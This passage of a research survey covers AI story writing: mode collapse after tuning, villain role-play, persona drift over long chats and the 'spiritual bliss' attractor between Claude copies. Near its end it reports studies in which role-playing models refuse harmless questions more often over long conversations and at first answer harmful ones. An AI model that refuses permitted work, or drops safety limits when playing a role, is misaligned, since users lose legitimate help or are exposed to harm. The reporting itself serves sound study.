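The last three rows are the clearest evidence that the software matters, because the models stayed the same and each version lacked only one part. The comparison with StoryWriter and StoryBox is less clear, because those systems wrote their prose with GPT-5.4. The editors sampled five sections and five sentences from every story, whatever its length, so the similar counts at both lengths don't show that long stories are as sound as short ones.

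Magnet's advantage also came mostly from the shorter passages. On the whole-story score, which covers logic, themes and character development, Magnet got 86.2 at 20 pages and Opus 4.7 with simple prompting got 87.1. At 100 pages, Magnet got 80.0 and Opus got 81.5. Removing the record of facts raised the number of problems in sampled sections from 48 to 78, but raised the number for the whole story only from 17 to 21. Magnet therefore seems to have improved individual sections without clearly improving the story as a whole, though with five stories per length, small differences are weak evidence. Magnet costs about $6 for a 20-page story and $30 for a 100-page one.

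ConStory-Bench included two systems that write in several stages. SuperWriter made 0.67 errors per 10,000 words and DOME made 1.03, both worse than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone, so planning software doesn't necessarily make up for a weaker model.

### Interactive stories

In an interactive story, the assistant also has to deal with a person who can do something unexpected at any turn. In *NARRA-Gym for Evaluating Interactive Narrative Agents*, Huang, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran nine models in the same software, so the models can be compared directly.

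A session starts when a user describes their mood or situation. In the paper's example, the user feels stuck in a routine, and the system plans a story about a burned-out worker who finds a hand-drawn map. The model under test creates the setting, the characters, an outline in acts and the opening scene. The software then handles much of the organizing by storing the user's preferences, the current goal, open conflicts, clues and past choices, and by having the model summarize the conversation every three turns.

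The software also controls the pace. It leaves a scene alone for the first few exchanges, then asks the model for a major change, such as a new place or an arrival, and forces a resolution after 14 exchanges. If the model's reply doesn't contain the required change, the software can edit the record of the scene to add a revelation or raise the stakes. When such a story keeps moving, the reason may be the software rather than the model.

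Three model judges rated stories from each of the nine models, using eight invented users. Average story quality ranged from 2.43 to 3.90 on a scale of 1 to 5, a large difference given that all the models ran in the same software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 at 3.48. Sonnet 4.6 was one of the judges, but 12 people who tried stories based on their own experiences also put these two models on top, though they disagreed with the judges about the middle of the ranking.

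A model with a high average score could still fail badly with some users. The scores for Opus 4.6 ranged from 1.38 for one user to 4.52 for another. Huang and colleagues didn't run the models without the software, so the experiment can't show how much the memory and pacing helped.

Huang and colleagues also read 65 of the stories to find what went wrong. Even the weak ones were usually grammatical and kept the scene consistent. The main problem was that what the person was resisting dropped out of the story, or the resistance turned into easy progress. The hardest user was Sara, a new mother who had hardly slept, with an average score of 2.49. The easiest was Hye-jin, a film composer with a creative block, at 3.71. Huang and colleagues think reassurance that comes too early can feel wrong to someone like Sara. A better record of the story's facts wouldn't solve this, because early reassurance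 doesn't have to contradict any of them.

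## How does tuning change the variety and style of stories?

When a base model and its tuned version each write 50 stories from the same prompt, the tuned model's stories are usually better written and more alike. Researchers call this sameness *mode collapse*, because the model's outputs concentrate on a few similar answers, plots or phrasings. It appears in most comparisons of base and tuned models, but researchers disagree about which part of tuning causes it.

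### Where the claim came from

In 2022 janus, who proposed the simulator view, described the problem in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post about text-davinci-002, an early tuned model from OpenAI. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the model strongly favored 97. Its stories also converged. When janus gave it the start of a story about Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who had said that a chatbot was sentient, the narrator walked out in one continuation after another.

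The post also described an older accident at OpenAI. Researchers had overtrained a GPT model to write text that a second program rated as positive, and its stories then ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The plot usually led there plausibly, but in one case the model broke off the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding.

Janus first blamed RLHF for the collapse in text-davinci-002, including in the post's original title. But OpenAI hadn't used RLHF for that model. It had fine-tuned the model on human-written examples and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Janus corrected the post, adding that RLHF also seemed to cause collapse, as in the wedding stories.

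A later post from the AI company Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. This model didn't concentrate its answers on 97. Across four prompts asking for random numbers, the base model wasn't consistently less certain than the tuned ones. An untuned GPT-3 model also wrote someone walking out in six of ten continuations of the Lemoine story, though at a low temperature (0.3).

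One commenter objected that the post was wrong to measure the model's uncertainty about the next token. That uncertainty may look normal even if every story ends at a wedding party, because the model can still phrase each sentence in many ways. The post's author agreed that the effect was hard to measure, and had tried embeddings but found that they placed similar texts far apart.

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) later repeated the number test under better conditions, with Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it. The base model chose integers from 0 to 10 fairly evenly. All the tuned versions favored 7, and the one with only supervised fine-tuning favored it least. Tuning therefore does narrow a model's choices, as janus claimed, but RLHF is not the only cause.

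### Can a tuned model write as different authors?

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) tested whether tuned models can still take on different implied authors. The prompts varied the implied author's education, sexual orientation, ethnicity and gender, as well as the audience and the type of story. Each of these six variables had three settings, including "not specified". Hamilton generated one story of up to 400 tokens for each of the 4,374 combinations of these settings, two phrasings of the request and three OpenAI models.

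The oldest model had been tuned only to follow instructions, the second had also been tuned with RLHF, and the third, gpt-3.5-turbo, had been tuned further for conversation. Hamilton used a program that groups texts by their vocabulary. Most stories by the two older models fit no clear group. Those by gpt-3.5-turbo formed many tight groups, such as one about a man called Kofi, a tree and a village. The names Amara, Rachel and Mary recurred regardless of which author the prompt described.

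Hamilton concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo was close to losing the ability to write as different authors. There is good evidence that the stories were repetitive, but this stronger conclusion rests partly on Hamilton's own reading of them. The prompts also described authors only by broad labels, and it isn't obvious how a 300-word folktale by an "educated" author should differ from one by an author with no education. All three models were tuned, so the study can't show how a base model would have done.

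### The diversity gap

*Mind the Gap* does include base models. Its researchers took 53 story ideas from Reddit's writing-prompts forum, each with at least 50 human responses. Five small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then wrote 50 stories of up to 500 tokens for each idea under three conditions:

- The base model continued plain text containing the idea and the first 20 tokens of a human story.
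- The tuned model continued the same plain text.
- The tuned model received the idea and the opening inside its chat template, with an instruction to write a story.

That makes almost 40,000 stories. The second condition separates the effect of the model's weights from the effect of the template, which *Narrative Flattening* couldn't do.

All five tuned models wrote stories that were less varied in wording and meaning than their base models' stories, as measured by the Vendi Score, even when prompted with plain text instead of the chat template. Using the chat template usually reduced variety further. Precision rose and recall fell, so the tuned models' stories were more convincing but covered less of the human range. The 50 stories for each idea started from 50 different human openings, which added some variety to every condition, so the gap might be wider without them.

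The researchers also tested two of the models, OLMo and OLMo 2, after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning reduced variety, DPO reduced it most, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks made little difference.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found that DPO isn't always the main cause. They measured variety in meaning at each stage for three lines of Olmo 3, all from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. These are averages over 15 tasks, including summaries, math and stories, as percentages of the base model's variety:

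| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think line's fine-tuning data came from only two other models, and the line lost most of its variety during fine-tuning, which left little for DPO to remove. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model and was fine-tuned on data from more sources. It regained some of the lost variety, so fine-tuning on broader data can partly undo a collapse. But both lines ended with about as much variety as each other.

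Tuning reduced variety in stories about as much as it did in the average task. The Vendi Score, which estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains, was 6.9 for 16 stories from the base model and about 2.6 for 16 from either tuned line. A model judge still chose the tuned stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. Some of that margin may reflect the judge's bias toward text like its own, or base model outputs that weren't really stories.

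Tuning made the Think line's stories more varied in wording but more similar in meaning. A score based on the number of different word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Measuring only the wording would have suggested that tuning made the stories more varied.

### What do assistants' stories have in common?

In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) measured what recurs in the stories of current assistants. They gave five versions of the request "Write a story" 1,000 times to each of the small models they tested, which came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words. Three of these were names (Elias, Mara and Elara), seven were jobs, and the last was "lighthouse", which appeared in 51.2% of the stories. More than half of Claude's stories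 were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

This table compares how often some of these words appear per million words of text:

| Word | Assistants' stories | Published novels, 2007–2021 | Stories in Olmo 3's post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 10.1 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

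The name "Elias" is about 900 times as common in the assistants' stories as in the novels. The characters' jobs, such as baker, fisherman and clockmaker, seem to belong to a quiet, pre-industrial world. Outside the core list, many characters restore, collect or look after things. The word "light" appears in 84% of the stories.

A request that specifies nothing is an extreme test, because the model has to supply every detail. Hamilton and Mimno say they saw similar behavior with more complex prompts, but they report no figures for them. They also studied only the content of the stories, not their sentence structure.

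The prose shows a similar pattern. In *Narrative Flattening*, Olmo 3's final tuned model used a narrower range of styles than the *New Yorker* authors and showed conflict, surprise or curiosity about half as often. By these measures, assistant style is even in tone and low in tension.

### Original poems and pleasant poems

West and Potts also tested how readers respond to the difference. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and two tuned versions of it wrote four-line poems about coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones. For each topic, the researchers took five poems from each model and had people recruited online compare the 15 poems in pairs. Each topic had three separate contests, in which readers chose the more original poem, the more pleasant poem or the one they preferred. The 12 contests had 60 comparisons each, or 720 in total.

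| Model | Wins for originality | Wins for pleasantness | Wins for preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Llama's own tuned version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu 3, another tuned version | 0 | 2 | 2 |

One of the base model's coffee poems begins "Adenosine wrapped in caffeine", while one by Tulu begins "Rich aroma fills the air". Readers judged poems like the first to be more original but didn't usually like them more. The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. Preference correlated modestly with pleasantness (0.34) and almost not at all with originality (−0.08).

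The experiment is small. Each contest had one winning poem, so the result for originality depends on four poems. If all three models had been equally good, the base model would have won all four contests about 1% of the time. Each poem appeared in only eight comparisons on average. The result is good evidence that this base model's best short poems were more original, but the experiment did not test long stories.

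### Why does tuning make stories alike?

One explanation is the raters' taste. If people slightly prefer pleasant writing, a model trained on their ratings will write pleasantly, and there are fewer ways to write pleasantly than strangely. West and Potts's correlations fit this account. Raters also usually judge answers to one prompt at a time, so they don't mark a story down for being nearly the same as those the model told other users.

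Another explanation is that the training method exaggerates whatever the raters prefer. RLHF usually rewards high ratings and penalizes the model for moving away from its starting probabilities. With a reward r for each story and a number β that sets the strength of the penalty, the ideal result is:

p(story after tuning) ∝ p(story before tuning) × exp(r / β)

DPO aims at the same result by a different route. Suppose that a model writes three kinds of ending, and that hopeful endings earn a reward of 1 and the others 0:

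| Ending | Before tuning | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopeful | 30% | 54% | 98% |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 26% | 1% |
| Sad | 30% | 20% | 1% |

If the penalty is weak, tuning on a consistent preference removes nearly every other kind of story, even if readers would have been happy with an occasional sad ending. The Conjecture post argued that the penalty should protect RLHF models from collapse, but it does so only if it is strong enough. Training only on outputs rated 7 out of 7, as OpenAI did for text-davinci-002, can have a similar effect because it discards every story that raters liked a little less.

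The LessWrong discussion *llms and literature where value actually comes from* suggests a more general version of this idea. Many errors are rare, so a model can avoid them by choosing whatever is most common. If it learns to do this with ideas as well as spelling, it will avoid unusual plots along with typos. This argument is plausible, but it is not an experimental result.

A third explanation is narrow training data. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of many sizes write stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labeled each story's genre, setting, main character and five other features. Variety increased with model size in base models but generally decreased with size in tuned models. In separate training runs, the more closely a model fit its tuning data, the less varied its output became,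 and adding more examples of the same kind reduced variety further. A large model may therefore lose more variety because it learns a narrow set of examples more thoroughly.

The lighthouse stories don't fit this explanation as well. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in Olmo 3's post-training data, and only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words. Many of the others were fan fiction, and some were crude or sexual. If the model's stories matched this mix, it would rarely write about Elias. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that tuning steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which leaves the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice. The 11 words did become more common in later stages, appearing in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% for DPO and 10.9% for reinforcement learning.

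However, the average story may be the wrong comparison. A model learns from fan fiction requests how to respond when a user asks for fan fiction. For "Write a story", the relevant examples are the stories written in response to requests that specify almost nothing, and Hamilton and Mimno don't count those separately. If lighthouses are common in those stories, narrow data could still explain much of the result.

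The three explanations are compatible, since biased ratings, a method that amplifies them and narrow examples would all reduce variety. Reinforcement learning alone seems to reduce it less. The Olmo 3 models that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning kept nearly all their variety in stories, but a model judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time. Their training did not reward good fiction, so there was little reason for their storytelling to change.

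### Can variety be restored?

*Mind the Gap* proposes *conformative decoding*, which mixes the base model back in at each token. The tuned model first picks the allowed tokens by nucleus sampling. The program then scores each allowed token x:

score(x) = γ log p_tuned(x) + (1 − γ) log p_base(x)

It turns the scores back into probabilities and samples from them. With γ at 0.5, the two models have equal weight. (The paper says that a higher γ would increase variety, but by this formula it would give the tuned model more influence.)

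In the example of the captain, the base model gave "door" a probability of 0.50 and "letter" 0.30, while the tuned model gave them 0.90 and 0.08. With p at 0.95, the tuned model allows only these two words. It would pick "letter" 8% of the time on its own and 19% of the time with the base model mixed in. The mixture could still never produce "violin", because the tuned model had excluded it. This restriction keeps out nonsense but also limits how much variety the base model can restore.

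The method increased variety for four of the five models and left precision about the same or slightly higher. For Llama 3.1 8B, the variety of wording within each prompt fell, though the scores across all prompts improved. The gains were modest. The method also requires running both models at once, so outsiders can't use it with most of the strongest assistants.

Springer and colleagues change the training instead. They split the probability of a story into two parts, where z is a short description of its content:

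p(story | prompt) = Σ p(z | prompt) × p(story | z, prompt)

Tuning should improve how well the model writes a given story without narrowing its choice of story. One method therefore puts a note before each pre-training document, listing things such as its topic and main events. During tuning, the model sees these notes but isn't trained to predict them. To write a story, the tuned model first generates a note and then follows it. These notes keep most of the variety the model learned in pre-training. In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this closed about 85% of the gap in story variety. But the method has to start in pre-training, so it can't fix an existing assistant.

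Prompting is easier. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several different stories in one reply increased variety but didn't close the gap. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gacha Decoding*, got better results by leaving the random choices to another program:

1. The model lists the decisions that will shape the story, such as the setting, the narrator and the ending.
2. It lists several options for the first decision, and the program picks one at random.
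3. It lists options for the next decision that suit the choices so far, and the program picks again.
4. The model combines the choices into several complete plans, the program picks one, and the model writes the story.

Once the program has picked ancient Rome, for example, the model can suggest gladiators or a plot in the senate, which might never appear in a general list of story ideas. When asked for a horror story about an apartment in Singapore, Claude wrote several stories in the second person with this method, but only third-person stories with the other methods.

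Geng and colleagues measured variety with a version of the Vendi Score that excludes stories well below the model's usual quality. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, ordinary sampling scored 5.25 and the new method scored 9.44. Raising the temperature to 3 lowered the score to 3.07, even when sampling was limited to the 10 most likely tokens. At a temperature of 5, with sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens, the score fell to 0.03.

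When Claude Opus 4.8 picked from its own lists instead of leaving the choice to outside randomness, its score fell from 10.08 to 6.75. Geng and colleagues examined these picks on the chat tasks and found that the model tended to choose options near the middle of the list. It could list unusual stories but seldom chose them.

This is strong evidence that current assistants can still write many kinds of story, even if they don't do so by default. The comparison doesn't include base models or human authors, so it doesn't show whether the method restores all the variety that tuning removed. Another limitation is that a model judged the quality.

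### Do assistants write good fiction anyway?

A story can be good even if the model's stories lack variety. In the blind test by Tutone and colleagues, readers rated AI stories about as highly as stories by people on Reddit. In the post *ok ai can write pretty good fiction now*, from about June 2025, an amateur novelist withdrew a claim made three months earlier that AI couldn't write good fiction. The novelist had asked Claude 4 Opus to avoid clichés and trust the reader, then to be even more spare. It wrote a very short story about a tired woman who skips work and goes to a farmers' market with her partner.

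The writer thought a decent literary magazine might accept the story, while one commenter called it "the usual slop". Kaj Sotala, whose stories with Claude had helped change the writer's mind, typically spends 10 to 20 messages discussing the characters before asking for prose. This probably also makes the stories more varied, because the person supplies details that the model would otherwise fill in with its usual choices. Even after a few stories, though, the novelist noticed that minor characters kept singing in a courtyard below the scene.

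The blogger nostalgebraist argued in 2026 that newer assistants are less uniform than older ones, but also less coherent as personas. If so, the findings from gpt-3.5-turbo are partly out of date. But the lighthouse stories show that assistants still write quite similar stories, at least when the user doesn't ask for anything specific.

Sameness can also be hard to see in stories that work well individually. The Hacker News discussion *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results* quotes the writer Gwern, who found that a large fraction of the contest's stories could be read as allegories about chatbots, typically about the powerlessness of AIs and the case for giving them more freedom. Most of the judges hadn't noticed this while reading the semifinalists. Allegories are easy to find once a reader starts looking, so a fair test would have people look for the same theme in a mix of human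 and AI stories without knowing which were which.

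## How well does a tuned assistant play characters unlike itself?

A base model needs no instructions to write a character. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), researchers had base models imitate Reddit users by giving them a thread with a username before each comment. The prompt contained no instruction to play anyone. It ended with the next speaker's username, and the model continued the thread from there.

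A typical role-play prompt tells the assistant that it is an expert actor, names the character, and adds a profile and a scene. Each line is then influenced by both the role in the prompt and the Assistant, the character that post-training has made the likely speaker whenever an assistant's turn begins. The two mostly agree if the role is a kindly doctor, but they conflict if it is a blackmailer who has to lie to his victim, because the Assistant is honest and considerate. Over a long scene, even a slight influence from the Assistant is likely to show somewhere.

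*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) found that prompts reliably changed how models behaved but left their internal representation of which statements are true almost unchanged. A model playing a medieval astronomer could insist that the sun circles the earth while still internally representing the claim as false. This is some evidence that a role leaves a more permanent part of the model in place, but it doesn't show that this part is the Assistant. A base model writing the same astronomer might also represent the claim as false, just as a novelist would.

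### Heroes and villains

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested whether assistants can play bad people. They used 800 characters from literary scenes, 200 at each of four moral levels assigned by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Other models acted as judges. They looked for places where the portrayal didn't fit the character's listed traits and gave each one a penalty from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The character's score was:

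S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

Here D is the sum of the penalties, Dₘ is the largest single penalty, and T is the number of times the character speaks. The last term compensates for the extra chances to make a mistake in a longer role.

| Level | Kind of character | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables* | 3.21 |
| 2 | Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| 3 | Egoists | 2.71 |
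| 4 | Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon in *Game of Thrones* | 2.62 |

By far the largest drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists, so selfishness seems to cause more trouble than outright malice. The overall effect is modest, though. Villains score 0.59 points lower than heroes on average, and under the formula, one extra penalty of the mildest kind lowers the score by 0.5 or 0.6. If their parts were equally long, the average villain was worse than the average hero by about one minor error.

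Negative traits drew an average penalty of 3.41, compared with 3.23 for neutral traits and 3.16 for positive ones. "Manipulative", "deceitful" and "cruel" were among the worst. In one scene from a fantasy series, Queen Maeve changes shape to try to seduce King Erawan and get into his tower. Claude Opus 4.1 turned this into a shouting match. Maeve called Erawan an arrogant fool and gave away the location of a key, and he threatened to send her back in pieces. Maeve's penalties of 5 and 3 would leave her with a score of 2.0 if she spoke ten times.

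Models often replaced scheming with open aggression in this way. Yi and colleagues suspect that safety training discourages deceptive language more than anger. Scheming may also be harder to write than aggression, because a schemer needs a hidden aim that shapes every line, and models in the guessing games described earlier had trouble keeping anything both hidden and fixed. Letting models reason before they answered didn't help, as their villains scored 2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without.

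General ability, as measured by Arena (a public leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes), didn't predict how well a model played villains. GLM-4.6, the best villain, came tenth on Arena, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first there but came 14th of 18 as a villain. Across all 18 models, the rank correlation between Arena scores and villain scores was about −0.02.

Yi and colleagues take the low scores of the Claude models as evidence that strong safety training interferes with role-play. Some of their figures don't fit this explanation well. Qwen3-Max's score fell by 0.65 points from flawed but good characters to egoists, and Grok 4's fell by 0.56, both more than Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop of 0.48. The study also didn't measure how much safety training each model received, and it tested no base models. It shows that assistants play selfish and deceitful people less well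 than kind ones, but it doesn't show that tuning is the reason.

### A comparison with base models

Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) included base models in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*. They assigned each model a simple personality, such as introverted, careless, or neither agreeable nor disagreeable. The model then answered interview questions or wrote an essay or social media post. GPT-4o rated every sentence for that trait, and a sentence counted as correct if its rating fell in the third of the scale that matched the assigned personality.

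The base versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B both got 41% of sentences right. Their tuned versions got 65% and 58%. Since the personalities were evenly divided among high, neutral and low, a model that ignored its instructions would get about a third right, so the base models barely followed theirs. The scores leave out sentences that GPT-4o couldn't rate, which were 39% to 65% of the base models' sentences, depending on the model and task.

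On this test, tuning made models better at role-play. But the test measures how well a model acts on a short description, which is what instruction tuning teaches. The result is weak evidence of how a base model would continue a novel after ten pages have established a careless character.

The tuned models were biased towards pleasant people. In its essays, GPT-4o got 93% of sentences right for personalities at the desirable end of a trait, such as conscientious, 60% for those at the other end, such as careless, and only 22% for neutral ones. When asked to be neither open-minded nor close-minded, it wrote almost only open-minded sentences. Shin and colleagues think human preferences during tuning may have favored desirable traits. The overall scores for base models can't be used to test this explanation, because they average over pleasant and unpleasant personalities.

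Tuning on different material can also improve an assistant's role-play. In *PersonaArena* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on 1,228 role-play examples raised Qwen3-8B's scores by about 22% over the starting model, and DPO raised them by about 28%. The paper calls the starting model "base", but this seems to mean only that it hadn't had the extra training. The test used new characters in the same simulated environment that produced the training examples, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with the test. Still, the results suggest that the effect of tuning on role-play depends a lot on which answers the tuning rewards.

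### Famous and invented characters

Pre-training data contains a lot about Harry Potter and nothing about a wizard a user invented this morning. In *Fame Fades, Nature Remains*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) measured how much this difference affects role-play. They created profiles of 109 famous characters and 102 invented ones, all with the same 38 fields and averaging about 700 words, and had five open tuned models play the characters.

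In interviews with one question at a time, the famous characters scored higher than the invented ones with all five models, by 0.05 to 0.18 points out of 5. In scenes with three characters and 18 turns, this advantage disappeared. Of 20 comparisons, 15 showed no significant difference, and in the other five the invented characters did better. As scenes lengthened from 6 to 24 turns, the famous characters' scores fell, while the invented characters' scores mostly held steady or rose.

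The mixture formula suggests a reason. When the scene opens, a famous name is strong evidence about how the character talks. After 18 turns, the text also contains many of the character's own lines, and the next line has to fit those too. If Harry Potter's first ten lines sound like a polite chatbot, the eleventh most likely will as well. An invented character starts without the advantage of a famous name, and each new line gives the model more information about how that character talks.

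To look for a cause, Jun and colleagues measured how strongly the smallest model, Qwen3-8B, attended to each part of the text, adjusting for the part's length. Between turn 6 and turn 24, attention to a famous character's dialogue history fell by half, and attention to the text the model was generating rose by about a tenth. The paper concludes that the accumulated conversation outweighs what the model learned in pre-training, which is hard to reconcile with its other conclusion, that the model relies less on the conversation and more on its own output and training.

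The adjustment for length may partly explain the puzzle. The history was roughly four times as long at turn 24 as at turn 6, so even with half the attention per token, the history as a whole may have lost no influence. The evidence that fame stops helping is therefore stronger than the evidence for why it stops.

All five models scored 0.05 to 0.30 points lower in interviews when the character had bad morals, and long scenes got worse as more of their three characters were immoral. Most personality traits made much less difference. These results support the villain study's findings, and they come from different characters and mostly different models.

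Qwen3-8B also attended much less to a profile's sections on motives and relationships than to its section on personality. Overlooking motives does little harm when the model plays a hero, because the Assistant's usual manner suits a hero anyway, but it does more harm for a poisoner, whom that manner doesn't suit.

### A hundred rounds in character

Shin and colleagues found little loss of character within texts of 100 to 300 words. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer conversations of just over 100 rounds, each consisting of one user message and one reply. Seven tuned models played eight characters, including HAL 9000, the vampire Lestat and Michael Scott from *The Office*. Six of the models had 4 to 49 billion parameters, and the size of the seventh, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is not public.

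In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character about childhood, fears or favorite books, or made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon. The researchers cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points and asked the same test questions after each cut, so only the preceding conversation differed.

A judge model scored the replies in the conversations from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria, which were fitting the character's background, matching the character's style, and avoiding slips such as mentioning being a language model. All three scores fell as the conversations went on, and they fell further when the user asked for help with tasks. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the number of tokens. When a model playing Lestat is asked for a recipe, it has little chance to show his character, and each plain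 recipe in the history makes another one more likely.

The models reverted to the Assistant rather than becoming erratic. On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's known traits and towards those of the same model with no role. They used fewer phrases typical of the character, such as Gaston's boast that no one fights like him, and more typical of the plain assistant. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished the model in character from the plain assistant had fallen by 41%. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some. A base model's characters may also drift, but they have no single default character to drift back to.

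The models also followed instructions less well when playing a character than when they had no role. In interviews, their answers to general instructions improved as the character faded. In conversations about tasks, answers improved at first and then got worse, with or without a role. These results are among the weakest in the study, because the judge agreed with a human rater only slightly more than chance would predict. On a separate test with automatic checks, such as whether an answer used four different conjunctions, models with a role also did worse at most of the points tested.

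The results for safety are more reliable, since the judge and the human agreed on 98% of refusals. At the start, models playing a character were more likely than plain assistants to answer harmful questions, but also more likely to refuse harmless ones. As the conversations continued, they refused more harmful questions and became more like the plain assistants. After interviews, they also refused more harmless questions. When asked how to stage a massacre for a TV show, Gemma 3, playing the witch Mary Sibley, at first gave atmospheric advice about silence and the smell of blood. After 102 rounds of interview, it refused to help "even for a fictional TV show".

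Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the character description at the start of a conversation has less influence as the conversation grows. If so, repeating the description every few rounds should help, and this would be easy to test. *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) lists more mundane problems that are common in long role-play: mixed-up formatting, repeated content and replies that grow longer every turn.

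### When assistants talk to each other

If a role fades into the Assistant, it helps to know what the Assistant does when left alone. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, a report published with the model in May 2025, describes 200 30-turn conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4. In at least 90% of them, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to spiritual phrases, emoji or silence. The word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per transcript, and one transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

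Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. An *attractor* is a state that a process tends to reach from many different starting points. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher who ran such conversations recalls that basically all of them went through the same stages, from consciousness to gratitude to bliss.

Even when automated safety tests gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, it reached the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. In one test, Claude started by planning a criminal network on the dark web and ended with short lines about a gateless gate.

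Anthropic says it didn't train the model to do this. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares it with asking an image model to copy a picture repeatedly, which exaggerates small biases until the result is a caricature. To use invented numbers, suppose the odds of a spiritual reply start at 1 to 99 and grow by 20% each turn because each copy slightly amplifies the mood of the last message. The chance of a spiritual reply is below 4% after 7 turns, but 71% after 30 and 99% after 50. Compounding like this would also explain why the copies typically didn't reach bliss when Anthropic let them end the conversation, since they stopped after about seven turns on average.

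Later models behave differently. In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported on 200 such conversations for each of several models:

| Model | Typical or notable ending | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchanges of single emoji | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Coherent but circular talk about being unable to stop | 55% |

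Anthropic found no bliss endings from the 4.5 generation onward, but *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the bliss stages within the first half of a conversation and stayed there. It reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B did too, while Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly didn't. The definitions may explain the conflict, since the paper counts "symbolic compression" as bliss, which could include the emoji exchanges that Anthropic puts in a separate category.

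Conversations with a set topic also become typical of the model. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had pairs of assistants debate 20 controversial subjects for 20 turns, with one arguing for and one against. When both speakers were the same model, the debates started out alike but ended with style and content characteristic of that model, whatever the subject. The same happened when neither speaker had a side to defend.

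When two different models debated, each moved towards the other, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly influenced its partners, which picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation itself. GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. So in a story where different models play different characters, the characters could gradually start to sound like whichever model has the strongest habits.

The Assistant character can change too. Ko and Geiping cite work on the "Assistant Axis", a direction in a model's internal activity along which models drift in long conversations, especially when discussing their own nature. None of these studies of conversations between models included a base model. It would be useful to have a base model continue the opening of a conversation between two assistants, to see whether that conversation also reaches bliss.

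Claude Mythos Preview wrote its strangest long stories when a user repeatedly sent only the word "hi". It seemed confused for about seven turns, then settled on an activity, often a serial story that ran for 50 to 100 turns and built to a climax at a round number. In one, 11 animals from Hi-topia set out to defeat the villain Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter. The model was free to choose its own characters. According to Anthropic, the stories often dealt with loneliness or the wish to be heard, and included mysterious figures who seemed to stand for the user, the model or both.

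## Is the assistant itself a character that the base model simulates?

When a tuned model plays a vampire for a hundred rounds, the vampire gradually turns into the Assistant. One view is that the Assistant is also a character, and that the model generates its lines the same way it generates the vampire's.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues call this answer the *persona selection model*. It says that a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems, and that post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines its personality, beliefs and goals. If so, one can predict what a chatbot will do by asking what this character would do. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to Andreas, janus, Shanahan and others, and mainly add a name and a collection of evidence.

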